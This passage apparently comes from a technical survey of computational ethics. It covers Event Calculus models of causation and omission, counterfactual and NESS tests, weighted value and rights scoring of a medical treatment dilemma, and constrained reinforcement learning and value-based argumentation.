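cons(sim1, give, 0, active).      cons(sim1, reaction, 1, ill).
cons(sim1, active, 1, reaction).  cons(sim1, allergic, 1, reaction).
cons(sim1, give, 0, reaction).
```

For the patient without the allergy, only the link from `give` to `active` remains.

Joined chains begin and end with events, so the program never derives that `ill` is a consequence of `give`. This is not a problem as long as the theory of the good evaluates events and counts the reaction as bad. The allergy and the drug both count as causes of the reaction. Many people would call the allergy a background condition, but the rules do not distinguish background conditions from causes. To apply an ethical principle about whether an agent used a harm as a means to a good end, the program can search the same links for a bad event that leads to a good one.

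### Three cases that the definition gets wrong

Now suppose the drug comes from an infusion pump, which runs until somebody stops it. The reaction requires a running pump, the drug inside it and the allergy. A nurse starts the pump at time 0. The robot also presses the start button at time 1, which makes no difference because the pump is already running.

The program nevertheless derives that the robot's press caused the reaction. Pressing start has `running` as an effect, and `running` holds at time 2, so the first rule counts it as a consequence of the press. The rule doesn't check whether the pump was already running. The reaction, which began at time 1, occurs again at time 2 because its preconditions still hold, and the third rule completes the chain. The conclusion also doesn't specify which occurrence of the reaction it refers to, since `cons` records only the time at which a chain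 begins.

In another case the pump contains harmless saline. The robot starts it at time 0. The nurse stops it at time 1, fills it with the drug at time 2 and restarts it at time 3, and the reaction occurs at time 4. The robot's action made `running` true at time 1, and `running` is a precondition of the reaction at time 4. Because 4 is later than 0, the program joins the two links and derives that the robot caused the reaction. This is wrong, because the nurse ended the robot's contribution and then made her own. The old axiom for `HoldsAt` requires that nothing clipped the fluent in the meantime, but the program does not require this when it joins the links.

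Neither error affects the medical test case that Berreby and colleagues ran in 2017, because a doctor acts only once, at time 0, in each simulation. The errors matter when several agents act on the same thing at different times, as happens in most hospitals.

The third case is a failure to warn. Suppose an automatic dispenser is about to release the drug, and the robot knows about the allergy but says nothing. The 2017 rules start every causal chain from an event or a fluent, and the robot's silence is neither. The causal trace therefore links the dispenser's release of the drug to the reaction and does not include the robot. If the robot's ethical rules forbid only actions that cause harm, it has broken none of them.

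### Omissions as events

*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) addresses the problem of silence by treating omissions as events. An omission occurs when all of an action's preconditions hold, no event with priority displaces it, and the agent doesn't perform it. The program pairs every action with its own omission, such as `omit(robot, warn)`, so it never has to represent inaction in general.

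An omission does not change the state of the world, but it has causal effects, which are the opposite of those of the omitted action. A warning would terminate the fluent `unwarned`, so omitting the warning initiates it. This fluent is a precondition for the dispenser to release the drug, and the rules above link the robot's omission to the release and then to the reaction.

This works only because the rules do not require a cause to change anything. The dispenser was already unwarned before the robot stayed silent, so under such a requirement the omission would have no effects and would again be missing from the trace. The lack of this requirement is also why the program wrongly implicates the robot that pressed a useless button.

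Berreby and colleagues assume that no action makes true what is already true. If a programmer allows the robot to press start while the pump is running, omitting that press has "not running" as its effect, so in the model the robot stops the pump by not pressing the button. Making a stopped pump a precondition of the start action prevents this. A press that would change nothing then no longer counts as an action, though automatic events can still occur without changing anything.

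Another rule treats an action as unavailable immediately after an agent omits it, so that the omission does not recur at every step. As a side effect, a robot that omits its warning at one step cannot give it at the next.

A trace can also contain many omissions. If three nurses and a visitor could each have warned the dispenser, the trace contains four more omissions with the same causal links as the robot's. This seems right as an account of causation, but the ethical rules must determine which of the five had a duty to speak, because the causal model does not distinguish between them.

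### Causing, enabling, preventing and excluding

The 2018 paper also distinguishes four causal relations based on whether an event brings something about or stops it, and whether that something depends on a choice.

| | An automatic event | Somebody's action or omission |
|---|---|---|
| Brings about | causes | enables |
| Stops | prevents | excludes |

If the robot hands a pill to the patient and he decides to swallow it, the robot has enabled his action, and his action causes the reaction. The program does not derive that the robot caused the reaction, because Berreby and colleagues treat only "causes" as transitive. Among legal philosophers, Michael Moore, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré hold that someone who merely makes another person's wrongdoing possible does not cause the resulting harm, whereas John Gardner holds that complicity is a way of causing it. A programmer who agrees with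 Gardner can add a single rule that treats enabling an action as causing whatever that action causes.

A lot then depends on whether the programmer writes the swallowing as an action or an automatic event. In the French version's medical example, a doctor gives a treatment that kills some patients, and then transplants their livers into others. The transplants are written as automatic events. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that this treats a decision the doctor might have made separately as part of the choice of treatment. If the transplants were written as actions, the treatment would only enable them under the 2018 relations.

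An event prevents an automatic event if it terminates one of the conditions that the automatic event needs, directly or through a causal chain, while the other conditions hold and the automatic event never occurs. Because the other conditions must hold, a driver who brakes on a deserted road has not prevented a collision, and a nurse who takes a pill away from a patient who isn't allergic to it has not prevented a reaction. The program checks whether the automatic event occurs at any time in the simulation, so if a nurse stops a reaction at noon and the patient has one in the evening, her action at noon does not count as prevention.

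### Four counterfactual tests

Someone who has caused harm can often offer a mitigating claim, such as that the harm would have happened anyway. The 2018 paper defines four tests for such claims. Let $\phi$ be an action or omission at time $t$ that brought about an outcome $\psi$. Among all possible courses of events in which agents do the same things before $t$, let $W_{\phi}$ be those in which $\phi$ occurs and $W_{\neg\phi}$ those in which it does not.

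- Counterfactual validity: $\psi$ would not have happened without $\phi$. The program looks at the one course in $W_{\neg\phi}$ in which everyone otherwise acts as they actually did, so far as they still can.
- Cruciality: nothing else could have led to $\psi$, so it occurs in no course in $W_{\neg\phi}$.
- Extrinsic necessity: $\psi$ was unavoidable even without $\phi$, so it occurs in every course in $W_{\neg\phi}$.
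- Elicited necessity: $\phi$ made $\psi$ unavoidable, so it occurs in every course in $W_{\phi}$.

Here is how giving the drug turns out in four versions of the story. In each version, the robot has only one chance to give it.

| Version | Valid | Crucial | Extrinsically necessary | Elicited necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot could have given the drug | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A nurse could also have given it, but didn't | yes | no | no | yes |
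| A dispenser would have given it automatically | no | no | yes | yes |
| Only the robot could have given it, and a nurse had time to give an antidote | yes | yes | no | no |

Berreby and colleagues suggest that validity, cruciality and elicited necessity tend to increase an agent's responsibility and that extrinsic necessity tends to reduce it. They don't treat this as a fixed formula. For example, most people will still condemn a gangster who commits a murder on orders, even if he pleads that another member of the gang would have done it.

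The tests also handle the saline pump. If the robot had never started the pump, the nurse would still have filled it with the drug and switched it on, and the reaction would still have occurred. The program still derives that the robot caused the reaction, because the 2018 paper keeps the old rule for effects. But the link is not counterfactually valid, so an ethical principle can exclude it.

To run the tests, the program needs a simulation for every combination of choices that could arise. In one of the paper's examples, Paul finds an injured driver. He gives first aid, moves the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. If Paul doesn't call, the driver recovers only partly, but Paul can then help him through rehabilitation to a full recovery. This example needs five simulations, including one of what actually happened. First aid is crucial to the full recovery,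 because without it the driver dies. The call is not crucial, because rehabilitation can also lead to a full recovery. It is still counterfactually valid, because without the call and with everything else unchanged, the recovery is only partial. There are only five simulations because many choices never arise once Paul has omitted an earlier one. If the choices were independent, each one would double the number of simulations.

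Both cruciality and extrinsic necessity depend on what agents could do, however unlikely they are to do it, and this has odd results. If the robot could have given the drug an hour later, its actual dose was not crucial, since it might have produced the same reaction without that dose. Extrinsic necessity has the opposite problem. Berreby and colleagues illustrate the concept with somebody who picks up money from the floor and keeps it, where someone else would otherwise have done the same. But if picking up the money is an action, every other passer-by could also omit it, so there is a course of events in which the money stays where it is, and the formal definition makes the loss avoidable. The example works as intended only if the program treats other people's behaviour as automatic.

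### Causes as necessary parts of sufficient sets

Counterfactual validity fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. In the talk *Éthique et causalité*, Bourgne (2023) considers three factories that each pour 60 litres of waste into a river, which becomes toxic above 100 litres. If any one factory had poured nothing, the river would have contained 120 litres and still been toxic, so by this test none of them caused the toxicity. Berreby and colleagues left such cases for later work.

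That work belongs to the Action-Causality-Ethics framework, which grew out of the four-model architecture. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) bases the framework on an action model that lets several agents act at once. The framework keeps the action and causal models as separate layers and merges the models of the good and the right into one ethical layer.

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, gave the causal layer a new definition of cause, taken from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually obtained. If three factories pollute a river and any two would have been enough to make it toxic, all three are causes, because each is a necessary member of a sufficient pair.

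The formal definition starts with single facts. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, let $S_t \triangleright \{e\}$ be the state that results if event $e$ alone occurs in it, and let $l$ be a fluent or the negation of one. An event $e$ at time $t$ is a direct cause of $l$ being true at a later time $t_l$ if and only if:

$$S_t \not\models l, \qquad S_t \triangleright \{e\} \models l, \qquad S_{t'} \models l \ \text{ for every } t' \text{ with } t < t' \le t_l$$

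So $l$ was false before the event, the event was enough to make it true, and it stayed true until $t_l$. Pressing start on a running pump fails the first condition, and starting the saline pump fails the third because `running` was false at time 2, so neither robot's action counts as a cause.

When an event has a compound triggering condition, the program looks for a minimal set of facts that was enough to satisfy the condition and takes the direct causes of each fact in the set. If several minimal sets were satisfied, it takes the causes from all of them. An actual cause of an automatic event is anything that caused its triggering condition, either directly or through earlier automatic events. The search stops at actions because Sarmiento and colleagues regard an agent's choice as the end of a causal chain.

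For the allergic patient, the triggering condition of the reaction is that `active` and `allergic` both hold. The direct cause of `active` at time 1 is that the robot gave the drug at time 0. No event in the story caused the allergy, so the program attributes it to an artificial event at time −1, which stands for whatever happened before the story began. These two events are the actual causes of the reaction. Every fluent persists in this framework, so the drug stays active and the reaction keeps occurring. Only the first occurrence counts as a cause of the illness, because the patient is already ill by the next one.

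A longer example involves a village that takes its drinking water from a polluted river. A factory making loudspeakers and a factory making life-saving medicine each discharge enough waste to disable the water treatment plant. If they start production at the same moment, both cause the village to lose its water. If the loudspeaker factory starts first, it is the only cause, because pollution is already above the threshold when the medicine factory's waste arrives, so the second discharge changes nothing that the model records. This matches most people's intuitions, although a resident might object that only lucky timing kept the medicine factory from being a cause.

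Sarmiento and colleagues would answer that the resident is talking about responsibility. Following Wright, they want the causal layer to be purely factual and to leave blame and excuses to the ethical layer. They make the same point against Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's influential definition, which handles cases with several causes by holding some facts fixed in ways that can contradict how the world works. The aim is reasonable, but a program is only as factual as its description of the world. Somebody has to decide to model pollution as a threshold instead of a quantity and a transplant as automatic instead of chosen, and both decisions affect who counts as a cause.

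Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their answer set program derives a causal link exactly when the link satisfies their definition, provided that triggering conditions are in a suitable normal form. The proof rules out mistakes like those in the 2017 rules, whose printed code derives links it was meant to exclude, but it can't show that the definition is the right account of causation.

Under the stricter definition, the robot again escapes blame for staying silent. Suppose again that the dispenser releases the drug because nobody has warned it. The absence of a warning is part of the triggering condition, so the program looks for what caused that absence. The warning was already absent at time 0, so the program attributes its absence to the artificial event before the story began, not to the robot. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* describes its action model as allowing a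 precise treatment of omission, but two years later Bourgne still listed omissions as causes, and prevention as a consequence, as future work. To handle omissions and also treat multiple causes soundly, a program would have to combine the 2018 and 2022 definitions, which differ on whether a cause has to change anything.

### The situation calculus, time and computing cost

The main alternative to the Event Calculus is the older situation calculus, which goes back to John McCarthy's work in the 1960s. In its basic form, a situation is the result of a sequence of actions rather than a point on a timeline. If $s_0$ is the initial situation, $do(\text{give}, s_0)$ is the situation after the robot gives the drug and $do(\text{withhold}, s_0)$ is the situation after it withholds the drug. The possible futures form a tree, which makes it natural to ask what would have happened if someone had acted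 differently. The Event Calculus places events on a single timeline, which suits stories in which things happen at the same time or without an agent. Berreby and colleagues note that the simulations in the ethical version of the Event Calculus bring it closer to the branching structure of the situation calculus.

Sarmiento and colleagues compare their results with Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski's definition of causation in the situation calculus. The comparison uses an electric circuit modelled loosely on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A man is strapped to electrodes, and current reaches him if the power is on and at least one of three parallel switches is closed. Switch 1 is closed at the start. At time 0 one person opens it while another closes switch 2. At time 1 one person closes switch 3 and another turns on the power, and at time 2 the man receives a shock.

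On Sarmiento and colleagues' reading, the situation calculus definition counts the initial closing of switch 1 as a cause, with switch 2 merely maintaining what switch 1 achieved. They object that no current ever passed through switch 1. Their own definition names switch 2, switch 3 and the power. They admit to having wondered whether switch 3 belongs on the list, since switch 2 was closed before it, but decided that being first bears on responsibility and not on causation. (Batusov and Soutchanski had themselves written that a broader definition would need explicit time and simultaneous actions.)

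Representing time explicitly increases the computation that the ethical versions of the Event Calculus need. A standard solver first replaces the variables with names in every possible way, so 10 simulations, 100 fluents and 1,000 time steps can turn the persistence axiom alone into a million rules. Changing the step from a minute to a second multiplies that by 60. Berreby and colleagues reduced the computation time by solving their models one after another and passing on only each model's conclusions. On the examples in the French version, this was 8 to 14 times faster than solving everything together.

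Continuous change is harder to represent. A drug's concentration falls gradually after each dose, and no step length is obviously correct. A program could miss a dangerous peak between two steps. Some systems, such as s(CASP), work backwards from a query, so they don't have to write out every rule in advance and can treat time as continuous. The 2017 axioms and causal rules would have to change before such a system could use them with continuous time, because they define effects by what holds at $T+1$, and a continuous timeline has no next moment.

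## Values as numbers, and the tests that compare outcomes

A causal trace can show that giving a drug led to a reaction, but not that the reaction was bad. To judge actions by their outcomes, a program also needs a theory of the good, a way to measure how good or bad each event is, and a test that turns the measurements into verdicts. The 2017 framework by Berreby and colleagues has all of these, and a worked example small enough to check by hand.

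### Marking events as good or bad

A programmer can state the good in terms of values, such as helpfulness, or in terms of rights, such as the right to life. The rules for values are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{good}(E,X,M) &\leftarrow \text{value}(M),\ \text{effect}(E,\text{involves}(X)),\ \text{effect}(E,\text{displays}(M))\\
\text{bad}(E,X,M) &\leftarrow \text{value}(M),\ \text{effect}(E,\text{involves}(X)),\ \text{effect}(E,\text{neg}(\text{displays}(M)))
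\end{aligned}$$

An event $E$ that involves $X$ people is good relative to a value $M$ if it displays $M$, and bad if it displays the negation of $M$. An event that displays neither is neutral. For example, curing patients displays helpfulness, and killing them displays its negation. The programmer has to list what counts as helpful, because the program doesn't work it out.

The rules for rights have a different default:

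$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bad}(E,X,M) &\leftarrow \text{right}(M),\ \text{effect}(E,\text{involves}(X)),\ \text{effect}(E,\text{neg}(M))\\
\text{good}(E,X,M) &\leftarrow \text{right}(M),\ \text{effect}(E,\text{involves}(X)),\ \text{not effect}(E,\text{neg}(M))
\end{aligned}$$

An event is bad if it violates the right. It is good if it involves people and the program can't derive that it violates the right, so no event that involves people is neutral. Relative to the right to life, changing a patient's bandage is good, and so is insulting him. The theory comes from what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", in which the good to be maximised is that people's rights are not violated. (Nozick himself rejected it. He thought that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal.)

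### Weights

The program then calculates how much each good or bad mark counts:

$$\text{people affected} \times \text{weight of their group} \times \text{weight of the value or right}$$

The weight of an event is the sum of its good marks minus the sum of its bad ones. Suppose a doctor tells four patients a painful truth, which displays honesty and the opposite of tact. If honesty has a weight of 3, and tact and the patients' group each have a weight of 1, the event weighs $4 \times 1 \times 3 - 4 \times 1 \times 1 = 8$. If the patients are children and the programmer gives children a weight of 2, the event weighs 16.

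The total for an action $A$, written $W(A)$ below, is the sum of the weights of all the events that $A$ causes. In the 2017 rules, an action is not one of its own consequences. A lie that causes no other events therefore has a total of zero, however much weight the programmer gives to honesty. Berreby and colleagues fix this in their longer French version of the framework with a rule that every action causes itself.

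### Five tests

Five tests turn these numbers into verdicts. Each permits whatever it does not forbid.

| Test | Forbids action $A$ if |
|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | $A$ has a bad consequence and no good one |
| Least bad worst consequence | the worst consequence of $A$ has a lower weight than the worst consequence of some alternative |
| Benefits against costs | $W(A) < 0$ |
| Act utilitarianism | $W(A) < W(B)$ for some alternative $B$ |
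| Rule utilitarianism | $A$ falls under a rule, and the totals of all the actions under that rule add up to less than 0 |

An action that does more good than harm passes the cost-benefit test, but it fails act utilitarianism if the agent could do something better.

### Three treatments for one disease

In Berreby and colleagues' medical dilemma, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease that is harrowing to live with, and simulates giving each to 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The rest stay as they were. Thirty of Gamma's 50 cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills, and the recipients would otherwise have died.

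In the simulation, the doctor gives the treatment at time 0, and the first cures and deaths follow at time 1. The deaths Gamma causes make the organs available, so its other 30 cures come at time 2. The program adds up all these consequences of giving Gamma without regard to how one led to another.

Every weight in the example is 1. With helpfulness as the value, a cure counts as 1, a death as −1 and an unchanged patient as 0. With the right to life, a death still counts as −1, but everybody else counts as 1, because the treatment involved them without killing them. Berreby and colleagues don't print the totals for the right to life, but their rules yield these:

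| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Total with helpfulness | Total with the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

The tests then permit the following treatments:

| Test | With helpfulness | With the right to life |
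|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | all three | all three |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | Beta and Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |

Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha. The least bad test chooses Alpha both times because it counts only deaths, which weigh −20, −25 and −30 under either theory of the good. Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, which kills more people than it cures, because all three treatments fall under a single rule about giving uncertain cures. With helpfulness, that rule's total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20.

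### Patients who come to no harm

With the right to life, each of the 100 patients counts as either 1 or −1, so the total is always 100 minus twice the number of deaths, regardless of how many patients are cured. A treatment that cured 79 patients and killed 21 would score 58, which is lower than Alpha's score.

A fourth treatment, Delta, would kill 20 patients and cure nobody. The test against purely harmful acts forbids Delta when the value is helpfulness but allows it when the value is the right to life, because the 80 unharmed patients then count as 80 goods. Under the right to life, Delta also scores 60, the same as Alpha.

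The doctor in the example has to choose one of the treatments. If she could also withhold treatment, that choice would cause no events in the program and would total 0. When the value is helpfulness, withholding ranks between Alpha and Beta, which seems reasonable. When the value is the right to life, act utilitarianism forbids withholding treatment, which kills nobody, and permits Alpha, which kills 20. The 65 patients whom Alpha leaves unchanged count in its favour only because the programmer wrote an event for a treatment that has no effect. If somebody adds a similar event for 100 untreated patients, withholding scores 100 and has the highest total. The least bad test also permits Alpha over withholding, because withholding has no consequences and therefore no worst consequence to compare.

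In the French version, Berreby and colleagues changed the rule for rights, arguing that an event isn't good merely because it violates no right. Each right now protects particular facts, such as a patient being alive. An event is bad if it ends such a fact and good if it restores one. No treatment brings anyone back to life, so the totals with a right to life become −20, −25 and −30, and withholding treatment is best at 0. If a programmer adds a right to health with the same weight, cures count again and the totals return to −5, 5 and 20, the same as with helpfulness. The choice of which outcomes to count therefore matters more than the choice between values and rights.

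The French version can also count a harm prevented as a good. In its trolley problem, a train is heading for five people. The agent can divert it onto a track with two people or push one man off a bridge to stop it. With a right to life, diverting the train scores 5 − 2 = 3 and pushing the man scores 5 − 1 = 4, so act utilitarianism requires the push.

### Dividing harms and grouping actions

In the 2017 program, Alpha's 20 deaths are a single event with a weight of −20. The French version divides the 100 patients into twenty groups of five and treats the death of each group as a separate event. Every treatment then has the same worst consequence, the death of one group, so the least bad test permits all three. Berreby and colleagues noticed this and offer a variant that adds up all the harm an action does before comparing, which selects Alpha again. Either version could be what somebody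 means by the least bad outcome: the original, applied to individuals, compares how badly off the worst-off person is, while the variant compares total harm. A programmer who divides patients into groups for convenience may not realise that this also chooses between the two meanings.

Rule utilitarianism also depends on how the programmer groups actions. The French version replaces the single rule about uncertain cures with two rules, one against supporting animal testing and one against using experimental treatments. Alpha was never tested on animals and falls under the first rule. Beta and Gamma have been through clinical trials and fall under the second. The first rule totals −5 and the second 25, so the program now forbids Alpha.

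Berreby and colleagues then add a second value, respect for the dead, which each of Gamma's 30 transplants violates. This lowers Gamma's total from 20 to −10. Act utilitarianism now selects Beta, whose unchanged total of 5 is the highest. But rule utilitarianism forbids Beta, because the rule it shares with Gamma has fallen to −5.

Philosophers who apply rule utilitarianism consider what would happen if nearly everyone adopted a rule. The program instead adds up the effects of all the actions on the doctor's list, as if she gave each treatment once, although she can give only one. In the 2017 example, adding a treatment that killed 21 more patients than it cured would bring the total for uncertain cures to −1. The program would then forbid all four treatments because of one that no doctor would consider.

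The printed 2017 code also mistakenly stores the totals under each rule without the names of the actions, so it counts two actions with equal totals only once. If a rule covers two actions at −10 and one at 15, the correct sum is −5, but the program calculates 5 and permits all three. The French version keeps the names and calculates the sum correctly.

### When two actions come out equal

Berreby and colleagues claim that the tests which compare an action with its alternatives (the least bad test, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism) "yield a unique permissible action". But in their own results, rule utilitarianism permits all three treatments. The claim also fails for the other two tests whenever there is a tie, as there is between Alpha and Delta with the right to life. Act utilitarianism permits both because it forbids an action only if some alternative has a strictly higher total.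 The least bad test also permits both, since each treatment kills 20.

In the French version, Berreby and colleagues withdraw the claim and draw a better distinction. Some tests permit only the actions that reach a maximum, so if there are finitely many actions, they always permit at least one, and several if there is a tie. Other tests set a fixed standard and may permit every action or none. Act utilitarianism is a maximizing test. The test of benefits against costs uses a fixed standard, and so does rule utilitarianism, even though its verdict on one action depends on the other actions.

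An agent that has to act still needs a way to break ties. Choosing at random would be fair given how the program describes Alpha and Delta, but one of them cures 15 people and the other cures nobody. The tie suggests that the theory of the good omits something that matters, and a programmer who notices the tie can add helpfulness with a small weight.

### Where the weights come from

Two of the framework's authors later criticised this way of using numbers. In *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023) object that such programs use random figures or ones elicited for particular cases, and offer no method for obtaining them. Arbitrary figures can bias the decision. Their system ranks the options instead. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) similarly criticises several approaches that train agents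 by reward for not clearly specifying where their moral values come from.

In the medical dilemma, the seemingly neutral choice of giving everything a weight of 1 means that curing one person of a disease makes up for killing another. The French version lets a programmer give a value separate weights for doing good and doing harm, because many people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. The table shows the totals for several values of $k$, where a death counts $k$ times as much as a cure, and includes the totals for a doctor who withholds treatment.

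| Choice | Total | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $15-20k$ | −5 | −25 | −65 |
| Beta | $30-25k$ | 5 | −20 | −70 |
| Gamma | $50-30k$ | 20 | −10 | −70 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This simple sensitivity analysis tests how far a verdict depends on a number nobody is sure of. If the doctor has to give one of the treatments, Gamma is best until $k$ reaches 3.5, and Alpha is best after that. If she can withhold treatment, Gamma is best only until $k$ reaches about 1.67, and then she should give nothing. People who disagree about the value of $k$ can still agree on this verdict, as long as their values are on the same side of 1.67. The calculation treats all cures alike, as the program does, including the 30 that saved someone's life. The same method works for respect for the dead. With $k=1$, Beta is better than Gamma once respect for the dead has more than half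 the weight of a cure.

No value of $k$ makes Beta the best choice, even if the doctor can't withhold treatment. Yet Beta isn't a foolish choice, since neither of the other treatments has both more cures and fewer deaths. With helpfulness as the value, it is also the only treatment that the program's version of double effect permits. (A ban on killing and a version of Kant's formula forbid all three.) Beta is never best because a weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge of what is achievable, and Beta lies just inside that edge. Treating half the patients with Alpha and half with Gamma would on average cure 32.5 per hundred and kill 25, while Beta also kills 25 but cures only 30. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, note that the same limit applies to learning agents whose designers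 try one set of weights after another.

A defender of weights can reply that the doctor should use the mixture, which beats Beta. In the French version she can't, because she has to give all her patients the same treatment. If she wants as many cures as possible with no more than 25 deaths, she should choose Beta, and no weighting of cures and deaths will express that policy. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a similar approach for learning agents, with a separate score for each value, so that the trade-offs stay visible, and policies selected to reach a minimum on each. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, but a hospital may find it easier to defend a limit on deaths than an exchange rate between deaths and cures.

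Another option is to learn the weights from people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that does this using comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Each member of a society judges which behaviour better serves a given value, and the algorithm learns from these answers how to score behaviours on that value. Members also choose which behaviour they prefer overall, and the algorithm learns the weights from these choices. It groups people with similar preferences and gives each group its own set of weights.

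In a simulation of firefighters, who balance professional practice against saving lives above all else, the learned model agreed with about 97% of unseen preferences. In a driving simulation with three values, the figure was about 91%. These results come from 15 and 28 simulated agents whose preferences the researchers had generated from weighted sums, so they show that the algorithm can recover weights that exist, but not that human preferences have this form. The algorithm also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. It produces several sets of weights, so the doctor must still decide whose to use. For example, if one group of patients thinks a death is as bad as a lost cure and another thinks it is five times as bad, the first favours Gamma and the second Alpha.

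### Success rates and certain counts

The program takes each treatment's success rate as an exact count. If Alpha cures 15% of patients, then exactly 15 of the next 100 recover. In the French version, this is because the disease has six variants, each treatment always has the same effect on a given variant, and the doctor knows how common the variants are but can't test for them. Even so, her next 100 patients may not have the variants in the same proportions as the general population.

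The usual remedy is to calculate expected values by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If every patient has a 15% chance of being cured by Alpha and a 20% chance of being killed, the expected total with helpfulness is $100 \times (0.15 - 0.20) = -5$. The expected totals for Beta and Gamma are 5 and 20. Act utilitarianism therefore gives the same verdict with expected values as it does when the counts are treated as certain. This holds for any weighted sum, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

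It doesn't hold for tests that involve a limit or a worst case. Beta has an expected total of 5, but if patients respond independently, there is roughly a 23% chance that it will kill more of the next 100 than it cures. A programmer who wants benefits to outweigh harms must specify whether that means on average or with some level of confidence. The least bad test fares worse, although Berreby and colleagues recommend it for decisions under uncertainty, where a cautious agent assumes bad luck. If each patient might die independently, bad luck could kill all 100 under any of the treatments, so the test permits all three. It singles out Alpha in the example only because the program contains no uncertainty.

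A limit can also apply to each case or to the average over many cases. If a hospital allows 25 deaths per 100 patients, a ward with 50 deaths and a ward with none meet the limit on average, though one of them has broken it badly. Singh and colleagues tested this difference with agents that learned to play a survival game. In one of their tasks, killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food, and farming is a slower alternative. They compared several training methods, including these:

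| Method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of score and killings | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on average killings | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit of one killing in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The agent with a limit on each episode almost always kept to it and scored about as well as the others. It still killed a creature in roughly half its episodes, as the limit allowed. The agent that used a weighted sum killed in 76% of its episodes and scored slightly more, so comparing the two is not quite fair. Its bad episodes may partly reflect a more permissive trade-off rather than the weighted sum itself. Comparing the two kinds of limit is fairer, but the difference in this task is small. It was much larger in a task about overharvesting wood, where the agent with a limit on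 the average exceeded the limit of one violation in 55% of episodes, compared with 10% for the agent with a limit on each episode. These results come from one game, with three training runs for each setting, and one run in the wood task failed.

Calculating expected values also doesn't make the original weights easier to assign or more accurate. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reports an objection by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who doubts that anyone can easily and accurately appraise every outcome with a single number. In his alternative, hypothetical retrospection, the agent imagines looking back on its choice from each possible outcome and considers whether the choice was defensible given what it knew at the time.

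In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) built this procedure into a planner that can apply several moral theories to the same uncertain sequence of actions. They tried it on the problem of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. A utilitarian theory in the planner still needs numbers for the outcomes, but the duty not to steal can belong to a separate theory, so nobody has to decide how many units of welfare a theft is worth.

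## Ranking values without numbers

Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot (2023), in *Différentiation des modalités du Bien*, criticise programs that add up every kind of good, using the example of a doctor who can either save one patient's life or spend the time handing out chocolates on the ward. If saving the life scores 10 and each patient's pleasure scores 1, then under act utilitarianism the doctor should hand out the chocolates when there are eleven patients on the ward. Raising the score for a life to a million only raises the number of patients needed to a million and one.

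People who reject this conclusion may hold that life is superior to pleasure, so that no amount of pleasure makes up for a death. Other objections to a common scale rest on incomparability. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a nurse can't decide whether to tell a patient a painful truth or spare him the distress. If the options were equally good, finding a slightly gentler way to tell him should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. A ranking can represent incomparability by leaving some pairs of values unranked, but numbers can't, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

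### Arguments and audiences

One way to use a ranking is to let it decide which arguments win. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, relies on a method he had developed in the early 2000s, the value-based argumentation framework. It consists of:

- a set of arguments
- a relation that records which arguments attack which
- a set of values
- a function $\text{val}$ that gives the value each argument promotes
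- a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values.

For an audience $p$, an argument $x$ defeats an argument $y$ if and only if

$$x \text{ attacks } y \quad\text{and not}\quad \text{val}(y) >_p \text{val}(x)$$

An attack therefore fails when the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. It succeeds if both arguments promote the same value. Three lines of answer set programming are enough to work out which arguments an audience should accept:

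```
defeats(X,Y) :- attacks(X,Y), val(X,V), val(Y,W), not prefers(W,V).
accepted(X)  :- argument(X), not rejected(X).
rejected(X)  :- accepted(Y), defeats(Y,X).
```

The program accepts an argument unless some accepted argument defeats it. (Argumentation theorists have several definitions of an acceptable set, but they agree on the examples below.)

### Hal and Carla

The standard test case comes from legal theory. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. He will die unless he gets more soon. Carla, who is also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, and Hal can take it without her knowledge or permission.

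The simplest version has two arguments, each of which attacks the other. The first, which promotes life, is that Hal should take the insulin because he will die without it. The second, which promotes property, is that he should leave it because it belongs to Carla. For an audience that ranks life above property, only the first argument's attack succeeds, so Hal should take the insulin. An audience that ranks property above life concludes that he should leave it.

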